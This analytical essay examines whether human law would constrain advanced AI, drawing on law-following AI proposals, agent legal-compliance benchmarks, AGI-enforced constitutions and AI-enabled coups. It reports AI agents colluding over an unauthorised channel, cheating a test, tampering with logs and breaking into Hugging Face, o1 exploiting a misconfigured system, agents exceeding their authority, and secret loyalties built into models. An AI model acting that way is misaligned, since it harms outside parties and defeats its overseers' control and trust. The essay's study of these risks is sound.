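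One reason for caution is that a law-following AI would obey any law, however unjust. If 49 states amended the Constitution to take everything Alaskans own, law-following AIs would seize the property. Human officials sometimes delay carrying out an order that is lawful but cruel, and AIs trained to follow the law might not. O'Keefe and colleagues see the democratic origin of law as an advantage over training AIs on somebody's idea of good values, but that advantage lasts only as long as lawmaking stays democratic.

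*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) treats law as a lower bound on good behaviour, to be combined with other methods. One of the three research directions it proposes is to train AIs to comply with the content of legal rules. An agent would avoid fraud and respect copyright as if it were human, even where the law doesn't yet apply to it. California's law on frontier AI similarly refers to conduct by a model that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

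Another approach is to have AIs use methods of legal reasoning in situations that no rule clearly covers. An AI might compare a new case with old ones, follow a rule's wording closely or consider the rule's purpose. The choice can change the answer. If a rule bans vehicles from a park, an AI that follows the wording might turn away an electric wheelchair, while one that considers the purpose would let it in.

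Kolt and colleagues also propose that developers copy legal structures. Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, sometimes requires agents to ask for clarification and limits how much they can delegate. Similar limits could apply to an AI that delegates work to other AIs.

Existing law would carry over into AIs only if they were trained on the rules themselves. Training an AI to reason like a judge and check with its owner when in doubt wouldn't be enough, because it could do both in a country that had abolished its courts. Training on the rules also raises questions that human law has never had to answer in this form. An agent may run on a server in Ireland for a user in Brazil and harm someone in Japan, so somebody must decide whose law it follows. Many crimes also depend on intent, and it isn't clear what intent would mean for an AI.

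### How well current agents follow the law

Two recent tests suggest that AI agents don't reliably follow even ordinary commercial law. *Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) had 11 models choose the main picture for a commercial web page, a design for T-shirts and caps, and images for a presentation to investors. The models chose from 200 photographs. Half came from the US National Park Service and were free for anyone to use, and half were copyrighted photographs from a commercial picture library. Each copyrighted photograph had a free counterpart of similar subject and quality, so a lawful choice was always available. No photograph had a watermark, so agents had to read the copyright notice in a file's metadata to tell whether it was free. An agent that picked one picture without checking would infringe about half the time.

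Each job came in four versions. One didn't mention copyright, one reminded the agent to respect it, one asked for the work in a hurry, and one asked for it in a hurry and told the agent not to worry about licences. The models dated from May 2024 to December 2025 and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. When the request didn't mention copyright, agents infringed about as often as people without legal training who did the same jobs. The reminder reduced violations, but agents were still substantially more likely to infringe than people who got the same reminder.

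The version that dismisses copyright comes closest to a test for henchmen, because the user makes it clear that they don't care about the law. Hui and colleagues found that proprietary models responded to it very differently from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The open-weight models became more likely to infringe. This is a problem for any plan to build law into AIs, because no developer can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

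*EU-Agent-Bench* (Lichkovski, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covered more areas of law with older and mostly smaller models. It used 600 harmless-looking requests, expanded from an original 60 and divided equally among data protection, copyright, competition, consumer protection, discrimination and scientific misconduct. Each request gave an agent working for an organisation in the EU a job it could do lawfully or unlawfully. Seven models each tried every request ten times, and a trial counted as lawful only if none of the agent's instructions to its software tools broke EU law.

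The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, acted lawfully in 55.3 per cent of trials and the worst, Qwen3 14B, in 38.1 per cent. Larger models did no better. Among three sizes of Qwen3, the smallest scored 52.7 per cent and the largest 45.1. The ranking is uncertain because the margins of error for the best and worst models overlap slightly. Lichkovski and colleagues also discarded trials in which a model never used the necessary tool, which left only about 30 per cent of trials in the most affected category.

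Giving Gemini 2.5 Flash the text of the relevant EU articles made a negligible difference. A one-line reminder had a larger effect in the copyright test. The reminder may have worked because it specified what agents should check, whereas an agent given a statute still has to work out how it applies.

These results are better evidence of how careful agents are than of how loyal they are to the law. An agent that forgets to read a copyright notice is careless in the way most people are, and better models may well stop making that mistake. Neither test offered an agent a large gain for breaking the law, and in 2026 AI agents repeatedly exceeded the authority that people had given them.

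### Continuity through company specifications

Existing law might also survive without a special effort to preserve it. *On Owning Galaxies*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ridicules the idea that shares in OpenAI will one day buy moons and galaxies, arguing that property depends on power and that a superintelligence would have more power than any state. In the comments, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that property could survive, as one of many possible outcomes, but accepted that a misaligned AI would leave nobody with anything.

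Alexander's argument concerns the documents in which companies set out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. During training, people or other AIs judge a model's answers against such a document, and developers adjust the model to give more answers that fit. Alexander expects future specifications to contain roughly what a company would tell a good remote worker: serve users well, don't break national law, don't embarrass the company, and defer to some sort of corporate board. He thinks the board would come to include the government once officials saw the national security stakes.

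Alexander thinks that if AI goes quickly from the level of a good remote worker to superintelligence, there won't be much time to change how companies align it. Policy-makers would then ask law-abiding superintelligences for advice, and the new order would grow out of the old one. The people in charge would also be rich and would want money to keep its value. A fast takeoff therefore helps his argument but weakens Assadi's case for AI property rights, which needs time for many AIs to become owners.

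One commenter objected that models cheat at programming tasks, so they can't have absorbed their specifications. Alexander conceded that they aren't fully aligned, and said he meant that whatever alignment they have takes this form. Another commenter thought the models cheated because training on programming tasks had rewarded it.

The post's author replied that the specifications are written for chatbots. They mostly cover refusing harmful requests and being honest with users, and contain little to guide a system able to seize power. A company would probably get bad press if it added a paragraph instructing future superintelligences not to kill everyone. Training a model on ordinary requests also gives little assurance about what it will do when it first has a real chance to escape control.

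He also pointed out that OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, which he thought contradicted the idea that they would uphold property rights. The two are compatible up to a point, because a model can refuse to violate property rights without enforcing them against others, just as an accountant can refuse to help with fraud without reporting everyone else's. But if a family's farm has already been seized, somebody has to make the thief give it back, and the present specification tells models to leave that to others.

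A company can also rewrite its specification whenever it chooses, whereas the US Constitution is hard to amend. Alexander argued on *On Owning Galaxies* that a chief executive would still find it hard to make the AI serve him alone. He would have to replace the alignment team with people who were loyal and extremely competent, and retrain every important model over several months without anyone alerting the government. Alexander compared this to a hospital boss trying to get the staff to poison the patients he disliked.

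This is a good answer to fears about one rogue executive. It is less convincing if the whole company would gain, as another commenter pointed out, because most of the people who could expose the plan would profit from it. A published specification doesn't rule out such a plan, since a company might publish one document and train its models on another.

Kolt and colleagues object that the public has little say in the principles AI models are trained on, because most alignment methods use policies that companies wrote or the preferences of individual users. This objection would apply even if every company were honest. A company may include an instruction to obey the law, but that instruction is then one clause in a private document, and the company decides what happens when it conflicts with the others. A statute requiring law-following AI would take at least that decision away from the company.

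If Alexander is right, property might survive without limiting those who hold power. He pointed readers to the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario he helped write, in which an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials controls the AIs. A commenter thought this committee had replaced shareholders as the ruling class. Alexander replied that anyone taking control would need help from many people who already have money and power, so money would plausibly survive. In his essay *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he discusses an argument that inequality would then survive too. If AI did all the work, nobody could get rich from a job or a new company, and if all investors had equally good AI advisers, they would all earn the same return. Someone who started with a thousand times her neighbour's wealth would keep that advantage indefinitely.

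### Sharing AGI through company law

*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes using corporate and property law to govern the development of AGI. One or more companies would build AGI and encourage people and governments around the world to buy shares. A government would set the rules for responsible development, the companies would strengthen their internal governance, and states could add international agreements where useful. The plan also calls for reducing the risk that shareholders will be expropriated.

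Others have called for a new international organisation or a government programme like the Manhattan Project. Bostrom describes his own model as "basically the status quo", though more exactly the status quo partly resembles it. He doesn't have great confidence in the model but wants people to be able to compare it with the other options. *Open Global Investment comparisons and critique* summarises one of his main reasons for proposing it: people have long experience with property rights and none with newly designed schemes.

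That experience comes from a world in which courts can make companies obey. The post on owning galaxies describes a chief executive who has aligned a powerful AI with himself, so he doesn't have to leave when his board tells him it has the legal right to remove him. Bostrom's shareholders would be safe from such an executive only if the AI itself treated the board's vote as binding, so Bostrom's proposal seems to need something like law-following AI inside the company. Wide foreign ownership might also help, since it would give other governments a reason to want American company law to survive. People with no money to invest would depend on a government that taxed the companies or held shares for them.

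### How an AGI could enforce a constitution

Company law and specifications leave enforcement to people and institutions outside the AI. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider institutions whose founding rules AGI systems would interpret and enforce. They argue that AGI would make it possible to build an institution that could spend millions, perhaps trillions, of years pursuing almost any goal its founders chose. The goal could be to keep decisions democratic, ban certain weapons or maintain reverence for a religion. They mostly argue that people with enough resources could do this if they wanted to, and leave open whether anyone will want to.

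Such an institution needs a lasting record of what its founders meant, and written texts capture little of this. With AGI, founders could leave behind a mind to answer questions that the text doesn't settle, either an emulated human or an AI designed to give mostly clear judgments. Computers can protect a stored mind from decay by comparing copies and repairing differences. If each of three copies has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting a given bit between checks, and the computers restore whichever value at least two copies share, they will keep a wrong value about three times in a trillion. With copies in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all. But error correction also preserves any mistake the founders made about what they wanted.

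The AGI also has to be motivated to carry out those intentions, and nobody yet knows how to ensure this. Finnveden and colleagues think AIs could eventually be more dependable than human officials, who also care about things like survival and status. Designers could test an AI in many simulated emergencies and might learn to read its thoughts directly. Finnveden and colleagues suspect that enough time and effort would solve the problem, but they don't predict that people will devote that much to it. If people fail to solve it and keep building stronger AIs, misaligned systems could end up in charge, so ordinary human politics probably wouldn't continue then either.

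An AI that starts out loyal might change as it learns. Humans seem to store their values in interconnected habits and intuitions, which new experiences can alter, and AGI may be similar. So for a hard or important case, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original AI and teach it only what it needed to know. The way the copy learned the facts might affect its judgment, so the institution could brief several copies differently and have them discuss the answer. It could frequently reset AIs doing routine work to a tested state. Others could supervise the AIs that needed long experience.

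Majority votes could deal with random changes. If each of 11 AIs has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted on some question, most of them will be wrong only about three times in 10,000. But if all 11 share a flaw or all accept the same bad argument, their errors are not independent, and they will agree on the wrong answer.

Some questions might still divide the copies. A very cautious institution could keep its AIs away from such questions, in the extreme case by halting philosophy or even technological progress. Finnveden and colleagues hope this would be rare. They also say that serious moral inquiry might lead very different institutions to the same conclusions, in which case only those that refused to inquire could keep distinctive values. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

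Outsiders could still overthrow the institution. The argument that it could prevent this depends on it starting with uncontested military and economic dominance, for instance because most of the world's powers set it up together. It could then build loyal AIs in far greater numbers than its opponents had, and watch everyone closely enough to stop them from making weapons of mass destruction, founding a rival institution or leaving to settle space. Natural disasters would be less of a threat, because AIs could use other sources of energy even if the worst of them blocked out the sun for a few years. Alien civilisations and the eventual exhaustion of resources would remain threats.

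Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher Will MacAskill, describes how AIs could enforce a constitution. A dominant power would train an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. All military and police AIs would obey the constitution, prevent others from building disloyal AIs, and consult the constitutional AGI about unclear cases. Stored copies of the original AGI would check whether working systems had drifted. A country could do the same within its borders, and two countries could bind themselves to a treaty if each could verify what the other's armed AIs were trained to do.

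A constitution enforced this way would constrain powerful people more than any before it. It is also nearly the opposite of what Katja Grace hoped for, because systems loyal to one document would control all the armed force, instead of it being spread among many agents.

MacAskill considers it reasonably likely that one power will dominate the world in the decades after AGI. He also expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the long-term future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or AI takeover. The one-third estimate also covers developments such as the settlement of space and the first people who never age, so it isn't a forecast for AGI-enforced constitutions.

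### Asking Madison and Hamilton

MacAskill compares reloading the original AGI to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to explain the US Constitution, instead of leaving that to the Supreme Court. But consulting both men would not always have settled what it meant. They had written most of the *Federalist* essays defending it, yet in 1791 Hamilton argued that it allowed Congress to charter a national bank, and Madison argued that it didn't.

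Madison also changed his position. As president, he signed the charter of a second national bank in 1816 because he thought years of practice and public acceptance had settled the constitutional question. A copy of Madison reset to 1787 would know nothing of those years. Somebody would have to choose between the younger Madison, who helped write the Constitution, and the older one, who had seen it in use.

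A newly designed AGI could avoid a tie by having one definite reading of the text, but its founders would have to agree on that reading before they trained it. People who can't agree on a rule often agree on vague wording and leave the argument for later. An AGI that gave clear answers would make such compromises harder to reach, because each side could test it beforehand and see what it would lose.

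Frequent resets could also prevent the kind of reinterpretation that has helped the US Constitution last. Kolt and colleagues recall that Alan Turing compared learning machines to the Constitution in 1950 because both adapt. The founders of an AGI-enforced constitution could let it adapt by telling the AGI to accept amendments and later court rulings, and MacAskill allows for values that include a procedure for revising them. Such a constitution could be changed to accommodate digital people. But it would guarantee the procedure for change more firmly than any particular right, so a majority large enough to use it could still abolish the protections that people wanted the AGI to preserve.

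### Hanson's criticism

Robin Hanson criticised an earlier version of MacAskill's view in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of the 2022 book *What We Owe The Future*. He argues that immortality alone produces neither stable values nor a takeover. Cities, firms and nations can outlive their members indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't die either, but programmers keep changing it and it still decays. Biologists long thought that individual bacteria were immortal, and bacteria compete fiercely without any of them taking over the world.

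The newer proposals rely on more than immortality. Firms and nations change partly because their members leave or die and the replacements want different things, and an institution run by identical AIs would remove that cause. Hanson's point that old software often stops working because everything around it has changed is harder to dismiss. A reset AGI would have the same problem after a few centuries. It would have to learn about an unfamiliar world before it could judge anything, and that learning could shift its values or let whoever taught it influence the verdict.

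Hanson also thinks that one power could impose its values everywhere only after an extremely fast takeoff, which he considers unlikely. This counts against MacAskill's belief that such a power is reasonably likely to arise, but it doesn't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who assume a dominant institution to show what it could do. Without such a power, a country could still have its AIs enforce its constitution, but it would have to compete with countries that didn't. If the constitution slowed the country's economy or army, the AIs would keep enforcing it while the country fell behind.

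In his book, MacAskill recommends preventing a premature lock-in by keeping many cultures and political systems alive, if necessary with international rules that stop any country from becoming too populous. Hanson replies that this would take a central authority able to limit competition between nations, and that such a powerful authority could lock in its own values.

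## The view that far stronger AIs would set human law aside

Training an AI to obey the law protects people only if the training works, and an AI that obeys to protect its own property may stop once it would gain more by stealing. Some writers expect both restraints to fail when AIs are far stronger than humans. They argue that law works among agents who are roughly equal or who need one another, and that AIs this strong would not need humans either.

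The argument goes back to 1751, when the philosopher David Hume imagined rational creatures who lived among humans but were too weak in body and mind ever to resist them. He thought people should treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not limit what people did to them and the creatures could own nothing. Hume believed people keep property rules because the rules are useful to them, and humans would gain nothing by keeping those rules with creatures who could never strike back. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than all of humanity, would put humans in the creatures' position.

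*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes the same point with a city run by mice. The city's founding laws let mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with options written on it. The mice own most of the property, and the human residents must use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares can't say when the humans would take over or how they would govern, but they predict that the mice would end up with little or no real power.

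The example may overstate how certain the outcome is for humans, because mice, unlike humans, can't tell when someone has broken the law. A toddler who inherits a house can't defend it either, but she usually keeps it because adults uphold the law on her behalf. The mice lose their city because nobody powerful has a reason to uphold the law for them. Assadi thinks AIs would have a reason to do so for humans, and Yudkowsky and Soares think they wouldn't.

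### Title deeds to a galaxy

The main post of *On Owning Galaxies* applies the argument to shares and land. It describes property rights as entries in government databases, which people already routinely ignore, and says it would be very strange if those entries still counted after a superintelligence arrived.

He asks readers to imagine being that AI. It can keep the universe and use it as it likes, or it can hand the universe to humans, follow their orders and perhaps be replaced by a newer model. He expects it to keep the universe. But an AI would have other options, such as taking nearly everything and leaving people the Earth. The exercise also assumes that the AI could take the universe without risk.

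The AI might not have to break the law. The post suggests that a superintelligence could get people to sign away their property in binding contracts, because humans would be no match for it in a negotiation. Courts would then enforce the contracts, and humans could be left with nothing even if everyone obeyed the law. Courts can already set aside a contract if one side lied or if the other couldn't understand what she was signing. They could extend that protection to anyone who deals with a much cleverer AI, but only if judges could recognise a bad bargain.

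Assadi argued that AIs would leave human property alone for fear that their own would be taken next. The post's author accepts that a group of AIs might respect one another's property because they would lose more by fighting, but he sees no reason for them to include humans. He compares this to the way people ignore the territory that dogs mark. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a similar comparison. If you saw a farmer take eggs from a hen, you wouldn't conclude that he was a thief and refuse to do business with him. Likewise, one AI could watch another rob a human without fearing for its own property.

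The comparison with hens shows that a property system can exclude some creatures and still be stable. It is less useful for the harder case of excluding those who already own property. Hens have never owned anything, whereas AIs would come into a world where humans already own things, trade with AIs and hold shares in the same companies. Removing humans from the system would mean cancelling contracts that other owners rely on.

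Property might also disappear in a future that goes well. *On Owning Galaxies* points out that an AI with humanity's interests at heart would have no reason to preserve whatever distribution of wealth existed when it took over. One commenter thought that property could survive in some scenarios but, assuming someone builds superintelligence, saw a more than 90 per cent chance that it wouldn't. In the outcomes where it doesn't survive, the AI has goals of its own, serves the considered values of humanity or a smaller group, or obeys a single person. The figure is a guess. A break with existing law would be a catastrophe for humans in some of these cases and perhaps a great improvement in others.

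Humans could also lose nearly all their share of wealth even if everyone obeyed the law. *Dos Capital*, a critique of an essay by Dwarkesh Patel and the economist Philip Trammell, argues that if AIs can own capital, they will earn the best returns and end up with all of it. Suppose that AIs start with 10 per cent of all wealth and earn 10 per cent a year, while humans start with 90 per cent and earn 5 per cent. If everyone reinvests everything, AIs will own 90 per cent after about 95 years. Human wealth will have grown a hundredfold by then, so people will be much richer but own little of what matters to those in power. *Dos Capital* predicts that AIs will take the rest by force if the human share falls too slowly for them.

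### Why a superintelligence might not spare the Earth

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky disputes the view that superintelligences would leave humans alone because the solar system has so much else to offer. He considers an AI that surrounds the sun with solar collectors. Leaving a gap so that light still reached the Earth would reduce its energy by about 0.0000000454 per cent. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune would be $77. Yudkowsky argues that Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. He would have to want to, and an AI would likewise have to care about something on Earth to leave the gap.

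This refutes the idea that wealth alone makes agents generous. But the Earth already gets its sunlight, so a closer comparison would be Arnault stealing $77 from you. He has little reason to do that either, because he would risk a fortune for very little. An AI in his position should leave Earth its sunlight if taking it carried more than about a one in 2.2 billion chance of losing everything. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore requires the AI to be almost perfectly safe from retaliation, including by other AIs. The calculation would be very different early on, when AIs had only the Earth's energy and materials.

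On AXRP, Assadi and Filan discussed how much damage humans could do. Assadi pointed out that insurgents who are bound to lose can still inflict serious losses on the winning side. Filan added that the more valuable the AIs' possessions are, the more there is to destroy, though AIs might also be much better at guarding them.

Yudkowsky also rejects the hope that comparative advantage would let humans pay for their sunlight. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each country wants 30 of both. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them to Sylvania for 15 hot dogs, it works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

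The calculation assumes that Sylvania and its workers will still exist whatever Freedonia does. It doesn't compare the gains from trade with what Freedonia could earn by taking Sylvania's land. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was no longer always worth the price of their hay. Yudkowsky estimates that a human body runs on 100 watts, so all of humanity needs about 800 gigawatts. An AI that cared about people could easily spare that much, but one that didn't would compare what people produce with what its own machines could produce using the same energy.

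Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a reason to seize the power supply. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence would always be short of energy, because it could always do something more with extra energy. He expects companies to build such AIs because AIs that keep trying are more useful. If an AI escaped to the woods with one solar panel and bothered nobody, he argues, its makers would consider it a failure and build another.

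He gives an example from OpenAI's tests of its model o1 in 2024. The model had to break into a program and find a hidden piece of text, but the program had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a badly configured control system, and used it to restart the program in a way that printed the text. This is good evidence that training on hard problems produces persistence, including in ways the developers didn't plan. It is weaker evidence that AIs would seek resources without limit, since the model was still doing the task it had been given.

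### Whether humans would be like ants

People who doubt that AIs would trade with humans often point out that humans don't trade with ants. The usual explanation is that ants have nothing humans want, or nothing humans couldn't simply take. Katja Grace argues in *We don't trade with ants* (2023) that this is broadly wrong. According to Assadi, her main explanation is that humans can't communicate with ants. Ants could do valuable work such as cleaning pipes if people could tell them what to do and agree on a price.

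Humans and AIs can already talk to each other, so this obstacle wouldn't exist. Even crude communication can be enough for trade. Macaques at a temple in Bali steal tourists' glasses and phones and give them back in return for food.

Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would be so slow compared with a superintelligence that they would seem little more than statues. If an AI thought a thousand times faster than a person, a one-minute answer would take almost 17 hours of its time. But it could delegate the conversation to a smaller AI that takes less computing power to run.

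Grace's reply is a good answer to the claim that trade would be impossible, but trade wouldn't necessarily keep the weaker side alive. If ants could talk, a builder might pay one colony to clean his pipes and still pour concrete over another colony that was in the way. The ants would be safe only if someone made him respect their claim to the ground, or if their work was worth more to him than the building.

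### People who use AI to seize power

A sharp break with existing law could happen even if AIs had no ambitions of their own, because a president, general or chief executive could use obedient AIs to take power and discard the Constitution's limits. Better methods for making AIs obey would make this easier, unless those methods also made the AIs refuse illegal orders.

O'Keefe and colleagues note that human employees can refuse unlawful orders. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, adds that even employees who obey may later tell the press. Most soldiers wouldn't fire on civilians even if ordered to, so a commander who wants to stage a coup can't count on his troops. Companies, governments and armies also stop working if enough people leave. A fully automated army would remove all these obstacles.

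In *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 paper for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AIs loyal to them personally. The head of an AI project could also build in a secret loyalty, so that military robots passed every test and then joined a coup after the army deployed them. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use its skill in strategy, hacking and weapons design to gain power gradually. The paper recommends that outsiders check AIs for hidden loyalties, that several groups share access to the most capable systems, and that governments buy AI for critical uses from more than one supplier.

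These measures restore the need for cooperation. If four companies supplied the army's AIs, a plotter would have to corrupt several of them. But someone has to impose the measures before the plotters are strong enough to block them, and some of the people with that authority might stage the coup themselves.

Scott Alexander argued that a chief executive would struggle to make a company's AI serve him alone, but the argument assumed that the executive would have to rewrite the AI's specification. A commenter on *On Owning Galaxies* suggested a way around this. Developers could train the AI to follow whatever specification the company had most recently signed and published. The chief executive would then need only the signing key and access to the website to replace the document at the last moment, and each preparation would look harmless by itself.

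Another commenter asked whether it would be a crime to add "work towards making Sam Altman god emperor" to an AI's specification. Alexander, who said he wasn't a lawyer, thought doing it secretly and with a real chance of success might be conspiracy to commit treason. That charge could be hard to prove, because the US Constitution limits treason to levying war against the United States or giving its enemies aid and comfort, and rewriting a specification before anyone has used force doesn't clearly fit either definition.

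Someone else in the discussion argued that fast AI would make coups more likely because much more would happen each year. Suppose a country has a 0.1 per cent chance of a successful coup in an ordinary year. If AI packed a thousand years of political events into one, the chance in that year would be about 63 per cent. The calculation assumes that only the plotters speed up. Courts, auditors and loyal forces could also use fast AI, though a constitution that makes them wait for a vote in Congress would put them at a disadvantage.

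The winners of a coup would probably keep many laws. They would still want people to pay their debts and drive on the right, and they might keep property rights too, since, as Alexander points out, they would need help from people with money. But they would have to abolish or ignore elections, term limits and any court able to remove them.

### How quickly AIs could pull ahead

The argument from superior power is strongest if one AI gets far ahead before anyone else can catch up or respond. Whether that could happen without new chips depends partly on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles. Software efficiency is how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing power.

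Suppose AIs do all AI research and the supply of chips is fixed. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research. But each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last, because researchers pick the easy ones first. The parameter *r* compares these two effects. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because the extra research more than makes up for the growing difficulty, and slows if *r* is below 1.

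In this simple model, efficiency is proportional to cumulative effort raised to the power *r*, and the rate of research is proportional to efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes 2^((1−r)/r) times as long as the one before. The table shows the results if the first doubling takes 12 months.

| *r* | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | 3 |
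| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 |

With *r* at 2, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model produces infinitely many doublings in about 41 months, which explains the word "explosion". In reality, physical limits would stop the process or *r* would fall. With *r* at 1.2, the same process takes about nine years. Progress would still accelerate, but governments and competitors would have longer to react.

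Davidson and Daniel Eth developed the model that Assadi discusses, and Davidson collected estimates of *r* from several fields. Assadi considers these estimates extremely noisy. He thinks the most reliable one, which is also the lowest, comes from the chess program Stockfish, because there was a continuous record of changes to its code. Other estimates use rough measures of effort, such as how many people in Britain took computer science degrees each year. In fields with good measurements, such as soybean yields, *r* is typically below 1, although estimates for semiconductors range from 2.5 to 5.

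Assadi concludes from this evidence that there is about a 50 per cent chance that *r* has recently been above 1 in AI. He gives a software explosion only a 5 to 10 per cent chance, because past progress also relied on growing supplies of chips and data. In an explosion there would be no time to build many more chips, and AIs would have to generate all their own data. He points out that someone sitting in a room can discover new facts about chess but not about geography.

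In a 2025 Forethought paper, Davidson and Tom Houlden gave a higher estimate. They thought that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance that software improvements would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that they would compress more than ten. These figures conflict with Assadi's less than they seem to, because they assume full automation and because three years of progress in one might still leave several companies close together.

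AI agents can already sustain some research on their own. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, describes how agents at OpenAI carried out research and development over several days in July 2026 to cheat on a test. This is evidence that AIs can supply research effort, but it doesn't establish the value of *r*, which depends on how much progress another doubling of effort would bring.

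Assadi expects AIs to join the economy gradually even as they improve, because their skills are so uneven. People who are very good at mathematics can usually also book a flight or change a light bulb, but AIs that win mathematics contests may not be able to. He therefore expects a long period in which AIs work with humans and come to depend on human property law. But seizing power may not require every skill. An AI that was excellent at hacking, planning and persuasion could be dangerous long before it could do many everyday tasks.

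A slow takeoff might only delay the point at which AIs set human law aside, since AIs could become far stronger than humans over fifty years as well as over five months. Slower progress would give people more time to build AIs that follow the law. It would also probably divide power among more AIs, but that would make people safer only if those AIs couldn't easily combine against humans.

### Whether AIs could combine against humans

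Assadi doubts that intelligence alone would let AIs act as a single group. He cites bargaining theory, which gives two reasons why fully rational agents can fail to reach a deal that would benefit them all.

One obstacle to a peaceful settlement is private information. Suppose that two AIs are fighting over property worth 100, and that a war would destroy 20 of it. If each believes it has a 70 per cent chance of winning, each expects to get 56 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both that much. If they knew that their chances were equal, each would expect only 40, and they could agree on any division that gave each more than that. But if an AI proves its strength by showing how its weapons work, its rival also learns how to defeat them.

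The other reason is that agents can't always bind their future selves. An AI that is growing quickly might promise to leave its rival half the property forever. But if both know that in five years it will be strong enough to take the rest, the rival may prefer to fight now. A plot against humans would face the same problem, because a weaker AI would want a guarantee before joining that the stronger ones wouldn't rob it next.

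Yudkowsky and Soares think AIs could provide such guarantees. AIs might inspect each other's minds to see whether they intended to keep a promise, or redesign themselves so that others could check. They might also build a third AI together that both sides trusted to represent their interests. Filan noted on AXRP that AIs have advantages over humans here, since their developers can record all their training data and examine every artificial neuron.

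Assadi calls a jointly built enforcer a "treaty bot" and finds it the most interesting of these possibilities. But neural networks are opaque even to themselves, so inspecting another AI's neurons may not reveal its plans. One side could also help build the treaty bot and hide a weakness in it that a less sophisticated partner might be unable to find.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people wouldn't be able to tell a trustworthy treaty-bot design from a fraudulent one. If treaty bots worked for AIs but not for humans, the strongest AIs could make reliable agreements with one another but not with humans. People could ask an AI to inspect the design, but they would already have to trust that AI, and it would need to be about as capable as the AIs on the other side.

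Better coordination among AIs could also help humans. If AIs could make perfectly reliable deals, the few that cared about people could make human safety a condition of cooperating. The others might agree, since by Yudkowsky's own calculation, sparing the Earth's sunlight would mean giving up very little. Only some AIs would need to care about humans, but those AIs would need enough power to bargain with.

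The number of AIs may also overstate the number of independent agents. Yudkowsky and Soares count many copies working toward the same end as a single AI. Grace hoped that millions of powerful agents would find it hard to arrange a takeover, but a million copies of one model might act together without having to arrange it. If four AI companies each ran a billion copies of one model, the result could be closer to four powerful agents than four billion.

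Enforcement would be a problem even among AIs that wanted law. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) considers what would happen after they had spread through space. If an aggressor conquered an occupied galaxy, the inhabitants of nearby galaxies might not learn of it for millions of years, too late for a court to prevent it. The paper proposes putting an AI enforcer on every space probe. Someone who hoped to exchange OpenAI shares for a galaxy would therefore need the law to control the probes before launch.

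### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI worked together against their instructions during a test of their hacking skills. They were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them used an unauthorised message board. According to Greenblatt, they developed a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheats, partly by trying to tamper with logs. During this period, agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

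Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that about 700 agents joined the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, OpenAI had earlier said that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked.

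The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI's offices. They stated that OpenAI had removed no information important to their conclusions beyond what the report identified. A LessWrong commenter on the report still criticised OpenAI for imposing very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. He wanted investigators to have the kind of access that America's transport safety board has after a plane crash.

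The incident is strong evidence that AI agents can organise on a large scale without being told to, but weaker evidence about a future alliance of rival AIs. All the agents came from one company and were trying to pass the same test, so they didn't have to divide a prize or worry about who would be robbed next. In that respect they were more like copies of one agent than the independent AIs that Grace and Assadi describe.

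The break-in at Hugging Face also isn't a direct test of whether AIs would obey the law when they had something to lose. A person who did the same could have gone to prison, but the agents had no property that a court could take and no future earnings to protect, so the incentives proposed by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein were absent. But O'Keefe and colleagues wanted AIs to refuse illegal acts even without such incentives, and hundreds of agents failed to do so. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the "motives" behind the most serious ones.

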